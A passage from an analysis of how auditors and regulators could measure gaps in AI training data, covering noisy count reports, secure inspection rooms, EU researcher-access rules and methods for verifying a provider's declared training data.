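| True count | Report with a threshold of 50 | Report with noise, 95% of the time | Predicted correct answers from the noisy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 50 | −60 to 60 | At most 33% |
| 3 | Under 50 | −57 to 63 | At most 33% |
| 30 | Under 50 | −30 to 90 | At most 35% |
| 300 | 300 | 240 to 360 | 39–41% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,940 to 3,060 | 50% |

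Neither method makes the counts of common facts much less accurate, but an auditor could not tell a politician with 30 documents from one with none. The protected count would still help a little. An auditor who expected 3–300 documents based on public text, and was then told "under 50", could narrow the prediction from 20–40% to 20–32%.

Noise affects totals for a whole subject far less. If the 2,500 politicians have 75,000 documents in total, noise of up to 60 changes the average by at most 0.024 documents per politician. The noise also stops users from finding one person's count by subtraction, because the difference between two noisy totals is typically wrong by about 40, more than the 30 documents a typical politician has. A threshold of 50 would not prevent this subtraction, because both totals are far above it. The service would have to give the same answer whenever someone repeated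 a query, or users could average the noise away.

An auditor who had only the individual noisy counts could average them, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. The average over 2,500 politicians would normally be within about one document of the true average. This works only if the service reports negative counts unchanged. If it replaced them with zero, politicians absent from the corpus would appear to have ten documents each on average, and the auditor would predict 25% correct answers instead of almost none.

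A total doesn't show whether a few well-known names account for most of the documents. The service could also report how many of the 2,500 politicians have no documents, 1–9, 10–99, or 100 or more. This needs twice as much noise, because a person who moves between bands changes two figures. Each figure would still usually be within 120 of the true number, or under 5% of the group. The number with no documents might be the most useful figure, because the NanoKnow models almost never gave correct answers about facts missing from their corpus.

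### A secure room for vetted researchers

In a secure room, researchers could read the documents behind a count and separate people who share a name. Lawyers already inspect training data this way. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out the rules that *The New York Times*, other publishers and Microsoft agreed to for one such inspection in their copyright cases. The rules cover only the data used to post-train OpenAI's models, because Microsoft maintained that it had no part in the other stages of training.

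Microsoft provides a laptop in a locked room during business hours. The publishers' lawyers and experts give five days' notice of a visit, and they may not bring in phones or cameras. They can ask Microsoft to install their own search software, and with prior notice they can leave programs running day and night. Microsoft may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies anything. Visitors may not copy training text into their notes, but they may record statistics such as the number of hits for a search.

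An auditor of knowledge gaps would want to take away those statistics, but the notes remain confidential to the lawyers and experts in the case. Researchers would need a rule that let them publish totals, perhaps after the provider had checked them for private details and trade secrets.

Auditors would also need a right of access. The closest existing right is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine of this size on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI will have to comply from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the Act allows scrutiny of ChatGPT beyond its search function, and lists training data among the things that affect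 how reliable its information is. It is unsettled how far the Act covers ordinary chat, in which the model may answer without searching.

Researchers can use Article 40 only to study "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. A study of false medical answers might qualify, and perhaps a study of false answers about politicians, but probably not one about medieval coins. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, researchers must first consider whether publicly accessible data would meet their needs. An auditor would presumably have to explain why questioning the model was not enough. That would be difficult for US case law, where good answer keys exist, and easier for the recent history of a small language community.

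The record so far is poor. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, and national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the first came from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which wanted to know how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI summaries. Nobody had obtained access by May, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had still not approved any request for internal data by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

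*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The team applied on the first possible day and waited about 80 working days for an answer. The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team members worked full time at universities but could not prove they were eligible, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided the case. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure involving the whole university, including its lawyers, data protection officers and security staff.

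Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. The Act requires companies to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns says these have been superficial so far. An auditor might request document totals by subject and then learn that OpenAI had never calculated them.

Researchers could abuse a secure room by leaking what they read, though the court's rules would make it hard to take much out. A provider could interfere more subtly, since approving the search software and preparing the copy of the data would give it some control over what visitors find. Researchers who hope to return might also soften their criticism. Article 40 reduces this pressure by having a regulator, not the company, decide who gets access. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, access can still end at any time, because the authorities keep monitoring whether researchers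 follow the terms of access.

### Inspection by a regulator that publishes only results

A regulator could choose several hundred subjects, have its own software sort the final training text by subject, and publish a ranking, such as the 20 subjects with the least text compared with public corpora. Outsiders could not send queries, so they could not extract a phone number digit by digit or check which novels the provider had used.

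The EU's AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider merely for refusing a request for information. Annex XI of the AI Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation for the office on where their data came from, how they filtered it and its main characteristics. This is more than the public summary contains, though it need not include totals by subject. The office's first formal requests were mainly about other matters, and nothing requires it to look for knowledge gaps.

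The computing would again be cheap. A random sample of 20 million documents, at 600 tokens each, contains 12 billion tokens. A small language model that cost 10 cents per million tokens could sort the sample by subject for about $1,200. Staff would cost far more, and regulators often lack them. Shen and colleagues give the example of American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration checked a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

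The main weakness of this design is that outsiders cannot repeat the work. A regulator could delay an embarrassing result or tone it down to protect a local company, and the public might never find out. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its subjects and software in advance. Outsiders could then question the model and see whether the thinly covered subjects produced more false answers.

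### Can anyone check what a provider discloses?

All three designs depend on the provider searching or showing the text it actually used. Questioning the finished model is a poor way to check this. A model can learn from a document without reproducing it, so a failure to reproduce it proves little. Reproducing a passage doesn't prove much either. Shen and colleagues cite work in which models completed texts word for word without having trained on them. Facts are even weaker evidence. A model that correctly names a councillor's party could have learned it from any of 30 newspapers, and a model that can't name it may still have had the articles in its corpus.

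A better check uses records from the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the provider to give a trusted checker the data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Their main test relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For any passage, the checker calculates

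memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this passage

If the provider used the passage at the stage it claims, this number should jump in the next saved copy and then slowly decline. The researchers confirmed this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and several Pythia models, and the effect was clearer in the larger ones.

The test is good at catching text that a provider claims to have used but did not. Choi and colleagues trained models that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared text in one stage of training. They could tell these models from ones trained on all the declared text by sampling only 1% of the training data.

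Omissions are harder to detect. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code from the website GitHub to one stage of training, the memorisation test found nothing unusual, because a checker cannot test passages they do not know about. Repeating that stage exposed the addition, since the declared data alone led to different parameters. But repeating training is expensive, so a checker can do it for only a few stages. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of extra text in a few stages. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, considers a simpler trick, in which a developer trains first on a private collection and then on the data it declares.

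This asymmetry matters more to copyright holders, who worry that a provider has left their work off the list, than to auditors of knowledge gaps. These auditors worry mostly about false inclusions, which would hide a gap by overstating the provider's coverage of a subject. Undeclared text on a subject would usually just make the model better than the auditor had predicted. Exceptions include secret training on the auditor's test questions and large amounts of undeclared junk that crowd out useful facts.

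Even so, a checker would have to look at each subject separately. Suppose a provider claimed that its training corpus of 20 billion documents included 75,000 about minor Latvian politicians, when it included none. Those documents would be 0.0004% of the corpus, far too little to notice in a general sample. A 1% sample of those documents alone would contain 750, which might be enough, but Choi and colleagues did not test such a narrow target. Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, so it could not verify all of the post-training that affects how often a model abstains.

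Newer methods try to avoid showing the checker everything. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's response to a declared dataset using a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the provider's computers keep a signed log during training. For every update, the log holds short fingerprints of the text and the model's parameters, and each entry depends on the one before. The system also repeats randomly chosen updates to confirm that the recorded text produces the recorded change. It made training a model with 2 billion parameters take up to 19% longer.

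A checker who has the log, the model and the data can find out whether a particular document was used in training. The log and the model's parameters are enough to confirm that test questions were left out. Liu and Sharma offer no guarantee for models that outsiders can use only through an interface, which include most leading commercial ones, so the checker would probably have to be a regulator or someone it appointed. The practical version also assumes that the provider cannot tamper with the logging software on its own machines. Since logging has to happen during training, the method could not be used to verify any model that already exists.

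Proving which files a model trained on does not prove that a description of those files is accurate. A provider could keep a perfect log and still publish a table that overstated how much medical text the files contained. To check the table, someone would have to measure how much of the text covers each subject. A regulator could confirm that they had used the right files by matching the files' fingerprints with those in the log.

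### What the same money would buy in questions

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests would take about 1.3% of the original computing, not counting any repeated training. For a $100 million training run, that would be $1.3 million. Liu and Sharma's logging could cost up to $19 million for the same run if it slowed a large model as much as it slowed their 2-billion-parameter one.

Direct testing is much cheaper than logging, even when people have to write the questions. If a specialist earning $30 an hour could write and verify 20 questions an hour, each would cost $1.50. At that price, $1.3 million would pay for about 870,000 questions, more than the 700,000 needed to cover 5,000 narrow subjects well. The wage and speed are guesses, but even if each question cost ten times as much, covering 5,000 subjects would cost little more than half as much as the logging. Auditors could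 also put the same questions to every provider's model, as long as they kept the questions out of the training data, whereas a verified log covers only one model.

Money can also pay for answer keys in subjects that lack them, where disclosure looked most useful. An archivist in Riga, for example, could write questions about town councillors whom no public database covers. The archivist would still need to know which subjects to start with. A regulator could help by publishing rough, unverified totals by subject, based on a sample that costs a few thousand dollars to sort. If a provider had falsified the totals for a subject, the archivist's questions would often reveal that the model did much worse than those totals implied.
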